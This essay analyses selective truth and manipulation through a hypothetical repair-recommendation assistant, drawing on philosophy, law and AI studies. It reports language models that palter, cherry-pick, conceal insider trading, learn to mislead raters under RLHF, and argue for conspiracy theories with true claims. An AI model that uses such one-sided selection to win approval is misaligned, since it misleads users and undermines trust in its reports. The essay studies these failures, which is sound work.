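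The assistant can exploit the customer without making them less rational. Douglas distinguishes influence that makes people's reasoning worse from influence that uses irrational reasoning they would have done anyway. A customer prone to selection neglect would overrate any one-sided report, so the assistant only has to supply one. The premise that changing beliefs through predictable errors is exploitation therefore applies to some true messages, even if to fewer than a list of biases would suggest.

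### How one message can do both

A single message can both inform and exploit someone, so the remaining premise, that no act does both, is false. What someone learns from a message determines whether it informs them, but whether it exploits them depends on how it changes their belief. A message can give someone a good reason to change their mind a little and also lead them, through an error, to change it a lot. The premise is tempting because definitions of persuasion often put rational persuasion and manipulation in separate categories.

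The repair report both informs the customer and exploits a bias. Its information justifies raising the customer's belief from 0.5 to 0.567, and the rest of the increase, to 0.986, comes from selection neglect.

Whether a message mostly informs or mostly exploits depends on the listener as well as the message, so asking which part is larger would not give each message a single label. The same report would count as exploiting a careless customer and informing a careful one, even though the careless customer would also have learned that five jobs went well.

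A listener who reasons well can still be steered, and one who makes an error does not always end up with a worse belief. People tend to assume otherwise, which is another reason informing and exploiting seem like opposites.

### A rational judge and a clever prosecutor

Kamenica and Gentzkow show how a speaker can steer a listener who makes no reasoning errors. In their example, a judge must decide whether to convict defendants, 30% of whom are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and so convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, whether or not they are guilty.

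The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the results honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, because each defendant is more likely innocent than guilty. A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a test that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones.

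Everyone in court knows that 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty. This test implicates all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Someone it implicates is therefore equally likely to be guilty or innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts all 60.

| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
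| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The investigation informs the judge, who can now be certain that 40 of the defendants are innocent. But the judge reaches no more correct verdicts than without it. The prosecutor has designed the investigation so that only the prosecution benefits from the information.

This works because the rules of probability restrict only the judge's average belief. That average must equal the 0.3 the judge started with, and it does if the judge ends up at 0 in 40% of cases and at 0.5 in the other 60%. The prosecutor leaves the judge certain of innocence in the cases the prosecution will lose anyway, and only just convinced enough to convict in the cases it wins.

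In the example, the judge is willing to convict at a 50% probability of guilt. Robertson notes that this treats convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one as equally bad, but finds that a prosecutor can still benefit when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions. If the judge required a 90% probability of guilt, for example, the prosecutor could get about 33 convictions per 100 defendants, about three of them wrongful. But the prosecutor must not underestimate the judge's caution. With the original test, the prosecutor would win no convictions from this judge, because nobody it implicates is more than 50% likely to be guilty.

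The prosecutor chooses what to find out, whereas an assistant already has the file. However, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome would be the same if the prosecutor could withhold results, as long as the judge knew how the investigation worked and could verify whatever the prosecutor disclosed. Their model also covers speakers who know everything but commit in advance to a rule for disclosing it, such as a school that reports only broad grades. It doesn't cover a trial where a defence lawyer can run other tests, because the prosecutor would no longer control all the evidence.

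A rule against exploiting biases would permit what this prosecutor does. Parmer (2023) raises a similar worry about nudges in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*. People can reason well when nudged, and the designer of the nudge can rely on that reasoning to lead them towards the designer's own ends.

### Leaving out true evidence to correct an error

Speakers can also use their knowledge of people's biases to make beliefs more accurate. Courts try to do this when they keep true and relevant evidence from a jury. In American federal courts, Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value as proof. According to *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"*, every item of evidence raises this problem, at least in theory.

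Photographs of a victim's injuries are a common example. Suppose the other evidence leads a juror to put the probability of a defendant's guilt at 0.33. A gruesome photograph is slightly more likely to exist if the defendant is guilty, so it should multiply the odds of guilt by 1.2 and raise the probability to 0.38. But the photograph upsets the juror so much that they multiply the odds by 5 instead, and reach 0.71. Their estimate is now 0.34 away from the correct probability, when without the photograph it would have been 0.04 away.

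The philosopher Alvin Goldman (1991) called this kind of practice epistemic paternalism. It violates the attractive principle that whoever controls the evidence should give a decision-maker everything relevant that they can easily provide. Goldman pointed out that courts regularly depart from this principle, for example by keeping hearsay and evidence of past crimes from juries without asking the jurors' permission. He judges such practices by whether they make people more likely to reach the truth.

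Less evidence might help for reasons other than bias. In *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, Lester, Persico and Visschers (2008) built a formal model in which processing evidence takes jurors mental effort. In the model, excluding evidence can make verdicts more accurate even though the evidence has value as proof.

These benefits depend on whether judges can predict how jurors will react. Temple Law School's *"Gruesome" Evidence, Science, and Rule 403* argues that courts have no workable way to measure the risk of unfair prejudice. Kooker (2018) objects to a part of the rule that lets judges exclude repetitive evidence, because it assumes that judges can know jurors' thoughts in a way they can't. If the juror in the example would have multiplied the odds by only 1.3, excluding the photograph would have made the verdict slightly less accurate.

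A judge who excludes a photograph prevents an error rather than exploiting it. But a speaker can also bring people closer to the truth by triggering a bias. Grundmann argues in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* that when people don't respond to evidence, someone can nudge them into true beliefs through automatic mental processes, sometimes including biases.

Suppose a customer is determined to hire the cheap repair firm and keeps excusing its failures. An assistant that disclosed all 20 jobs but opened with a vivid account of a burst boiler would use availability bias to counteract confirmation bias. If this brought the customer's opinion close to what the record supports, the assistant would have informed them in every sense considered so far, partly by exploiting a predictable error.

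This makes it harder to identify illegitimate influence by its use of bias. A rule against every use of a bias would prohibit the burst boiler example but allow the one about the prosecutor's investigation. Perhaps the boiler example should be prohibited, since the assistant decided for the customer how to correct their thinking and might be wrong about what needs correcting. But that would be an objection to the assistant's paternalism, because the customer now has a more accurate belief.

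### Is there a neutral way to speak?

A defender of the assistant might say that all communication is selective. Nobody can mention everything they know, and what they do mention has to come in some order. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) describe framing as a natural and unavoidable feature of human communication. Sher and McKenzie make a similar point about single facts. A speaker can call a cup a quarter full, three-quarters empty, or twice as full as one that is an eighth full, and there are infinitely many other equivalent descriptions. Defenders of nudging similarly argue that some food has to be at eye level, so a cafeteria might as well put the healthy food there.

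Selection can't be wrong in itself, because an assistant that leaves something out or puts one fact before another is only doing what every speaker must do. Even the plainest summary of the file could be either "Six jobs succeeded and 14 failed" or "14 jobs failed and six succeeded." Both are fair, but they might leave customers with slightly different opinions. If an assistant's answer left customers with an opinion somewhere between those two, we couldn't say that it had misled them.

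But some selections are better than others. Two fair summaries may differ a little, but a customer who hears only about the five successes will form a very different impression from the one either summary would give. The assistant can't excuse this by saying it had to be brief, because "six of its 20 jobs succeeded" is just as short as "it did five jobs well".

Having to select facts also doesn't justify selecting them to mislead the listener. If the assistant could mention only five jobs, it could pick them at random from the 20 on file. Those five might make the firm look better or worse than it is, but nobody could predict which.

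## What could mark selective truth as wrongful

An assistant that picked five of the firm's 20 jobs at random would pick five successes about once in every 2,584 answers. The customer would then get the same report, and form the same false belief, as if the assistant had deliberately looked for successes. Yet the random assistant would only have been unlucky, while one that looked for successes seems to have wronged the customer. Since the reports are identical, the difference must lie in how or why each assistant chose what to say.

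The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) offers a comparison. On a packed subway train, everyone bumps into other people, but Jones takes advantage of this to bump a job rival out the door just before it closes.

The obvious difference between Jones and the other passengers is that he did it on purpose. Intent is one of five features that might separate a misleading selection from a fair one. The others are hidden influence, trickery, carelessness about reasons, and whether the listener would object if they learned how the information was selected.

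### Intent to mislead

Many philosophers define deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) adapts this definition to AI systems. The definition doesn't require a false statement, so it can cover cherry-picking and paltering.

Ward and colleagues define intent by behaviour, which avoids guessing what an AI system is thinking. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if the outcome is part of its reason for acting, meaning that it would be willing to do something else if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

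Suppose the repair assistant reports five successes because customers who think well of a firm give higher ratings. If a customer were certain to think well of the firm whatever they heard, describing the whole file would not lower the rating. The assistant therefore intends the customer's good opinion. But suppose training had taught it only to keep answers short and cheerful. It would then report the successes even to someone whose opinion couldn't change, and the false belief would be a side effect.

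Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, similarly asks whether a model preferred an output because it would mislead. He defines deceit as producing an output that misrepresents what the system knows, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. To show that behaviour alone can't establish deceit, he imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, which looks deceitful even though the second toss has no connection with the trade or with anyone's beliefs.

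Shkolnikov tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in the role of a trading system that had acted on a secret tip about a merger. The models had to say whether they had received non-public information before the announcement. In some versions the manager reading the answer already knew about the tip, so a false "no" couldn't mislead her. When she didn't know, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. The effect depended heavily on the question's wording, ranging from 8 to 59 points for Gemma and from 1 to 25 for Qwen.

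These were false denials, but the same comparison would work for true statements. If the repair assistant gives the totals to customers who have seen the file and only the successes to those who haven't, the chance to mislead is probably affecting its choice.

Even that wouldn't show where the strategy came from. Shkolnikov gave some models an objective and a motive for concealment, and gave others instructions on how to conceal the tip as well. The instructions raised the preference for concealment by another 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. He concludes that no experiment he knows of has shown a model with a deceptive objective of its own.

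Requiring intent may also be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the work of Marcia Baron, who argues that people can manipulate by being reckless about how they get their way. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to be using the gifts to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to.

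### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. People who later discover such an influence tend to feel played.

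This definition doesn't require false beliefs, and Susser and colleagues explicitly include the exploitation of cognitive biases. They think putting healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, but that nutrition labels are not, because labels help people reflect. The definition also fits the five reported repairs, because the customer can see the successes but can't easily see the rule that picked them.

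However, some manipulation is open. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* includes a borrowed example about a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She may know what he is doing. In another example, a man openly offers drinks to a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, hoping she will relapse and miss out on a promotion they both want.

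Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts to hide an influence. In their view, a manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware of the scheme. Klenk objects that this makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. A car salesman who plays on buyers' pride would be manipulating only the buyers who don't notice, even though he treats them all alike. Klenk also worries that governments would respond by teaching the public to spot tricks, which is easier than restraining the people who use them.

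Many participants in Enke's experiment neglected the hidden numbers even though they knew the rule that hid them. A speaker who openly announced a policy of reporting only successes could therefore still benefit from selection neglect. The announcement would help some listeners, but under a test based on hidden influence, the speaker might not count as exploiting the rest.

### Trickery into a faulty state of mind

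Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares manipulation to adjusting someone's psychological levers away from their ideal settings. He defines it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. One ideal is that beliefs should be true. Another is that people should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to the situation.

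The second ideal makes this account useful for selective truth. A charity that doesn't mention how much of its income goes on salaries and other overheads is trying to keep a relevant fact from donors. In another of Noggle's examples, a couple, Jack and Jill, are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, because he can bully her more easily when she is anxious. The reminder is true, and Jill already knew about the possible layoffs, but they are irrelevant to the decision.

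Noggle judges the attempt by what the influencer thinks is true and relevant, much as we judge a lie by what the liar believes. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, to make a listener give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves, is not manipulating. So no technique is manipulative in itself. The assistant that opened with the flooded kitchen to make a bad firm look good would be manipulating the customer, but not the one that opened with a burst boiler to correct a customer's wishful thinking.

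But a speaker who sincerely holds a foolish view also passes. Noggle accepts that a racist who stirs up fears he shares isn't manipulating anyone, though he is doing wrong in other ways. By the same reasoning, someone convinced that all 14 failures were the customers' own fault could leave them out without manipulating anyone. Other people also can't easily tell whether a speaker is sincere, so Noggle thinks people should mostly police their own manipulation through guilt.

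In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) challenges the idea that manipulators have to make people reason badly. Manipulators care whether a reason works, and a good reason sometimes works better than a bad one. In his main example, a man plans to tell someone an outrageous lie in two months. To win her trust, he spends those months giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and claims she can easily check. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating her all along, even though he gave her only good reasons.

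Noggle could reply that the man was trying to create trust that he thought misplaced. That seems right, but it judges the man's intention rather than what he said. Each piece of advice would pass any check for truth, relevance and completeness. An assistant could likewise give full and fair answers for months, making its customers more likely to believe one cherry-picked report. Nobody could discover this by examining the fair answers one at a time.

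### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator uses a method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons the person has to do so. The test is whether the speaker would have used the method even if it hadn't revealed such reasons. Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* renames this "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan with great care.

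The account explains Gorin's example well. The man gave good advice because it earned trust, and would have given bad advice if that had worked better. The account also describes an assistant trained on approval. If reporting five successes earns high ratings, training will reinforce it whether or not those successes are a good reason to hire the firm.

Indifference is common, so Klenk's definition covers many sellers, as well as parents who coax small children without explaining why. He accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. His test therefore can't mark selective truth as wrongful without a further account of when indifference is acceptable.

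Klenk also doubts that most AI systems can aim to reveal reasons, because he thinks they don't understand even causes. He wrote this before chatbots could explain their advice at length, and the objection is weaker against chatbots that can. But a chatbot that can give someone good reasons doesn't necessarily choose its answers because they provide good reasons.

### Whether the listener would object

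Under the remaining test, a selection is wrongful if the listener would object to the speaker having used it on them once they learned what it left out and the policy behind it. This test resembles earlier proposals. In 1980, the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed two questions for identifying manipulation: whether the interference is deceptive, and whether it is contrary to the "putative will" of the people subject to it. Gorin has suggested a norm that people shouldn't hide their intentions from someone whose interests those intentions affect.

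This test separates the two assistants that gave identical reports. A customer who learned that the assistant had picked five jobs at random might regret the bad luck but would have little complaint about the method, whereas one who learned that it had searched the file for successes would have a complaint. The woman who received two months of good advice would also have a complaint if she found out about the planned lie.

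The answer may depend on which customer we ask. Someone set on hiring the cheap firm might be glad to hear only good news and resent a fair report. It helps to ask people about the policy before they know which firm it will favour. Few people looking for a repair firm would then choose an assistant that reports only successes, whatever the file contains.

Asking the listener is also a way to handle well-meant corrections such as the burst boiler. Some customers would thank an assistant that described a vivid failure to counter their wishful thinking, while others would find it condescending, so the assistant could ask which kind of help they want.

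A person may also have no objection to an influence that philosophers call manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss argues that people who value their autonomy needn't reject all manipulation, since courtship often involves a good deal of it. Some manipulation would then be acceptable on a test of this kind.

### Four hard cases

The five tests disagree about quite ordinary examples of selective truth:

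- A defence lawyer thinks her client is guilty. She presents only evidence that helps him, and everyone in court knows that this is her job.
- A history teacher tells a class of 12-year-olds that the First World War began after an assassin shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand. She leaves out the alliances, which they will study later, and some pupils conclude that the murder was the whole cause.
- A doctor tells a smoker about a patient who died of lung cancer at 52 and left two young children. The story is true, and the doctor thinks the smoker underrates the danger.
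- A repair assistant has drifted into reporting only successes, because customers gave higher ratings to answers that did so. Neither the assistant nor its developer intends to mislead anyone.

| Is it wrongful or manipulative because of… | Defence lawyer | History teacher | Doctor | Drifted assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to mislead? | Yes, if she wants jurors to think him innocent | No | No | No |
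| Hidden influence? | No | No | Possibly | No, since nobody intends it |
| Trickery? | Yes, if she hopes jurors will overlook something relevant | No | No | No |
| Carelessness about reasons? | Yes | No | Only if any frightening story would have done | Yes, if it has aims at all |
| The listener's likely objection? | No | No | Probably not | Yes |

How we judge the lawyer depends on what she is trying to do. She may only want the jury to see that the prosecution hasn't proved its case, which could be true. She may also expect the prosecutor to supply whatever she leaves out. But she would presumably use any lawful evidence that would persuade the jury, so she still counts as careless.

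The teacher passes every test. She knows that some pupils will get the wrong idea, but she isn't aiming for that, and she chose the facts to help them understand. The doctor's case is less clear on the test of hidden influence. The smoker knows that the doctor is trying to persuade him, but may not notice how much a single vivid death affects his sense of the risk.

The tests for intent, hidden influence and trickery all fail to mark the drifted assistant's conduct as wrongful, because each requires someone to be trying to do something. Yet the customer is as badly misled as before. Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition might change the result for intent. Under that definition, the assistant intends the customer to have a good opinion of the firm if its choice of facts depends on their producing that opinion, whatever happens inside the assistant.

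The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other ways to deal with systems like this. We could drop the requirement of intent, say that the system manipulates only in a looser sense, or call it manipulative because its designer took too little care. The last option seems fair to the repair customer. A developer who trains on ratings given before any work is done can foresee that good news will get higher ratings.

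The listener's objection is the most promising of the five marks because it is the only one that makes the drifted assistant's conduct wrongful but not that of the other three. That result depends on the details of the cases, however, since a smoker who had asked for statistics and no stories would have good reason to object to the doctor.

In one of Gorin's examples, a doctor clearly goes too far. A 90-year-old woman wants an expensive treatment that her doctor has already decided not to give her. He truthfully tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do, so that she will turn it down herself. The smoker's doctor could explain why she told her story without losing the smoker's trust, but this doctor couldn't explain his wording without revealing that his patient never had a choice.

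Intent still matters for how much blame someone deserves. A developer who discovers the drift and keeps the assistant running because customers like it deserves more blame than one who never knew.

### How working rules decide

Regulators often judge a message by its likely effect on the audience rather than by the speaker's state of mind. Under its 1983 policy statement, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, the overall message it leaves, and doesn't have to prove that the advertiser meant to mislead.

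True statements can fail this test. Kraft advertised that each slice of its processed cheese contained five ounces of milk. Kraft did use that much milk, but the advertisements implied that a slice also had the calcium of five ounces of milk, and processing removed about 30% of that calcium. The advertisements were an example of paltering. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's order against Kraft in 1992, and it didn't need to decide whether shoppers had made an error or a sensible inference.

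Disclosing everything may not be enough either. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), the defendants mailed cheques, usually for $3.50, to people and businesses. According to the small print on the back, anyone who cashed the cheque agreed to pay a monthly fee for internet access. The court held that the mailing was misleading despite the disclosure. Fewer than 1% of the 225,000 customers billed had logged on. A regulator could use the same reasoning against an assistant that disclosed all 20 jobs but made the failures easy to miss.

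American securities law is narrower. Under Rule 10b-5(b), a company may not make untrue statements of material fact, or omit material facts needed to keep its statements from being misleading. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), investors sued a company whose subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil. The company hadn't discussed a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, and its share price later fell about 41% when it reported losing storage business.

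The Supreme Court held unanimously that this part of the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to telling them he had dessert. By this standard, an assistant that said nothing about the repair firm would not break the rule, but one that reported five successes would have told a half-truth. Investors suing under the rule must also show that the company meant to deceive or, in the lower courts' view, was at least reckless. This requirement comes close to Baron's account of manipulation.

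European consumer law restricts omissions more. Article 6 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats a commercial practice as misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, "even if the information is factually correct", and lead them to make a purchase or other decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Article 7 covers omitting or obscuring material information that the consumer needs, but allows for limits of space and time. An assistant could therefore cite those limits to defend a short answer, but they wouldn't justify making it one-sided.

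The EU's Court of Justice has also held that a trader can mislead without meaning to, in a 2015 case about a Hungarian cable company that gave a subscriber a wrong date. In *Compass Banca* (2024), it accepted that cognitive biases can impair the decisions of even the average consumer, whom the law assumes to be reasonably observant.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act applies specifically to AI but sets a much higher bar. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A wasted call-out fee would hardly count as significant harm, but a dangerous gas repair might.

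The word "purposefully" seems to exclude the drifted assistant from the prohibition, though the words "or effect" seem to cover it. In its 2025 guidelines on the prohibition, the European Commission counts presenting misleading information as a deceptive technique, and recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques nobody intended, for instance by gaming reinforcement learning from human feedback. The guidelines aren't binding, so the courts will settle the question.

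Developers' own rules set no threshold for harm and rely more on intent. According to Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude "never tries to create false impressions of itself or the world", including through technically true statements. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should not mislead users by lying or by "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding".

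The rules use the words "tries" and "deliberately", so an assistant that had drifted into reporting only successes might not break either rule as written. Anthropic adds a check that is closer to the listener's objection. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects the person would be upset to learn about, it should treat this as "a red flag for manipulation". The drifted assistant would fail that check, provided it recognised how it was selecting information well enough to apply the check.

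## What language models do with true but selective information

The assistant that drifted into reporting only successes could have done so even if its developer had penalised lies. Suppose the developer trains it on customers' ratings out of 10 and deducts six points for any false statement. The ratings below are invented.

| Answer about the firm | Customer's rating | Deduction for falsehood | Reward in training |
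|---|---|---|---|
| "All 20 of its jobs went well" | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| "It did five jobs well" | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| "Six of its 20 jobs succeeded" | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The deduction shifts training from favouring the lie to favouring the cherry-picked answer about the five successes. A larger deduction wouldn't help, because it never applies to that answer. Training would favour the full record only if the developer also penalised omissions, or collected the ratings after customers had found out how the repair went.

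An assistant wouldn't necessarily become honest if suspicious customers gave wholly favourable answers lower ratings. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a 2011 model by Dziuda in which some speakers are honest and others are strategic. The strategic speakers report some unfavourable evidence to appear honest. An assistant that learned from suspicious customers might similarly add one minor failure to its five successes.

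### What the raters can check

The incentive to mislead is strongest when the people or models giving the ratings can't check the answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were right, even when the answers were wrong. One task was answering questions about a story.

But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward model in this task was not given the story. The model in training was given so little of it that in 86–88% of cases it couldn't have worked out the answer. When they repeated one version of the experiment with a newer model and gave the whole story to both the reward model and the model in training, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

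Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they didn't repeat the tests on people. Their result suggests that a model can learn to answer correctly when it has the facts and the grader can check them. The repair customer rates the answer without seeing the file, like the reward model that had no access to the story.

Some evidence suggests that reward models also prefer persuasion that is hard to notice. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a chatbot that slipped short arguments about universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone) into ordinary conversations. For 437 of its replies, they generated an openly persuasive reply to the same message and scored both with a reward model. The covert reply scored higher in 67% of pairs, and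 in 80% of the pairs where the open reply also mentioned basic income. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to argue briefly and in passing, though the scores don't show whether it would also learn to omit information.

A language model that knows more than the other side isn't necessarily good at exploiting that advantage. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language models bargained with each other over text and could mislead each other or withhold information. Those with private information didn't get better prices, because they made softer opening offers and conceded more.

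### Training small models to please shoppers

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures what happens when training rewards users' immediate satisfaction and nothing penalises falsehood. It uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. It mainly compares two small language models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after this kind of training on human feedback.

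In the shopping test, a customer sees the prices of three products, while the assistant also has information about their features. One customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles such as pollen. Two models had the filter, and the cheaper of those cost $302. The third cost only $268, but the assistant's information didn't include its filter type.

Before training, the assistant correctly recommended the $302 model. Afterwards, it recommended the $268 one as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and praised it for being bagless. It didn't mention that the cheaper model's filter was unspecified, or that the $302 model definitely had the right one. Liang and colleagues give this as an example of paltering. But the assistant also called the cheaper model popular with customers, which its information didn't support, so the answer wasn't purely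 selective truth.

Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping test after training. The figure is probably in percentage points, because the accompanying chart shows the share of answers that contained paltering, but the paper doesn't specify the unit. The rise was much smaller on political prompts (4.1%) and on BullshitEval (7.9%), a set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant.

Training also made the assistant much more likely to make false claims. When its information showed that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. The researchers' estimates of the models' beliefs suggest that these stayed largely accurate but that the models became less likely to report them. Because training did not penalize lying, it gave the models no particular reason to favor selective truth over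 lies, and they learned to use both.

Paltering may have been the more harmful behavior. Liang and colleagues scored how well each purchase served the buyer, then compared the scores for answers with and without paltering, adjusting for three other kinds of misleading language. Paltering was associated with a score 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower afterwards, when the difference was larger than for any of the other three. Paltering may not have caused all of this difference, however. If the trained assistant paltered mostly when a cheap product lacked something, buyers in those cases may already have faced a harder choice.

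The measurements of paltering are also not very reliable. In a check on BullshitEval, ten people judged 30 answers for four kinds of misleading language, including paltering. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.11 for paltering and ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 across the four kinds. The judges saw only the customer's question and the assistant's answer, so they often couldn't know what the assistant had left out.

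The main results instead relied on another language model as the judge, which matched the human majority on 70% of the paltering cases. The judge's errors are unlikely to explain a rise as large as the one in the shopping test, but they make the smaller rises less certain.

No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment on 2026 models, which are far more capable and are trained differently. The paper also tested larger models from 2024 and early 2025, but without retraining them. In those tests, GPT-4o-mini paltered more when it had to serve both the user and a company with different interests. The repair assistant is in the same position if its developer profits from happy customers.

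The website for *Machine Bullshit* suggests simulating what would happen after a conversation before asking people for feedback. According to the site, this drastically reduced misalignment in related work. In the repair assistant's case, customers would see how a repair by this firm would probably turn out before they rated the answer. An answer that cited five cherry-picked successes would then be much less likely to earn an 8.

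Telling a model to be truthful may not be enough if training rewards success with an audience and doesn't penalise breaking the instruction. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. Such behaviour emerged even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

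### Arguing for conspiracy theories with accurate claims

Models without such training follow an instruction to be accurate much better, so researchers can test how persuasive they are when their claims are mostly true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Participants then had a text conversation with a language model that argued either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

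One experiment, with 814 people, used the standard GPT-4o without requiring it to be accurate. In another, with 818 people, the model was instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| | Standard GPT-4o | GPT-4o told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief after it argued for the theory | +11.9 points | +4.6 points |
| Change in belief after it argued against the theory | −12.9 points | −11.0 points |
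| Average accuracy of its claims for the theory (0–100) | 67.5 | 85.6 |
| Average accuracy of its claims against the theory (0–100) | 87.0 | 89.9 |
| Share of its claims for the theory rated false | 22.8% | 5.9% |

The instruction cut the model's ability to promote the theories by more than half but didn't significantly reduce its ability to argue against them. This makes sense if persuasion depends on having plenty of facts to offer. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* describes experiments in which chatbots were most persuasive when their arguments were full of facts and evidence, but tended to become less accurate as they included more. A model can find many more true facts to use against a false theory than to support it.

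GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to do so accurately. It often started by presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, the effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of the standard effect.

Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to the conversations in which the model didn't argue as instructed. But those conversations account for only about 3 points of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6. In the conversations where the model did argue for the theory, the effect was still only 7.6, so having to be accurate seems to have weakened its case as well. This split is approximate, partly because the model may have declined to argue for the theories with the least evidence.

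#### Local and global truth

The remaining effect shows why checking each claim isn't enough. Costello and colleagues distinguish an argument's local truth (whether each of its claims is true) from its global truth (whether its overall conclusion is true). For example, someone could argue for the false conclusion that the moon landings were faked by correctly pointing out that the astronauts' photographs show no stars, while omitting that the exposures were too short to capture them.

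Costello and colleagues suggest that the model did something similar, emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context, and putting true claims side by side in ways that implied false conclusions. They call all of this paltering, although some of it is closer to cherry-picking or salience manipulation. They infer it from how accurate and persuasive the conversations were, and didn't count how often the model used each technique.

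In the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate on average, the standard model still raised belief in the theory it argued for by 11.5 points, and the model told to be accurate raised it by 5.1. Widespread falsehood was therefore not necessary to persuade people. But the researchers didn't assign theories to accuracy levels at random, and theories with some truth in them are probably easier to defend both accurately and persuasively.

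#### Did the false claims do the work?

The model told to be accurate still made some false claims. Each conversation contained about 12 checkable claims relevant to the theory. If 5.9% of these were false and scattered at random, about half of the conversations would have contained at least one false claim. A single striking falsehood could change someone's mind, so we can't attribute the whole 4.6 points to true statements.

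Another language model, Perplexity's Sonar, rated the claims. Earlier research found that its ratings agree well with those of professional fact-checkers, but it could still have missed subtle errors. The researchers counted a claim as false only if it scored below 40 out of 100, which leaves a grey area above that cutoff.

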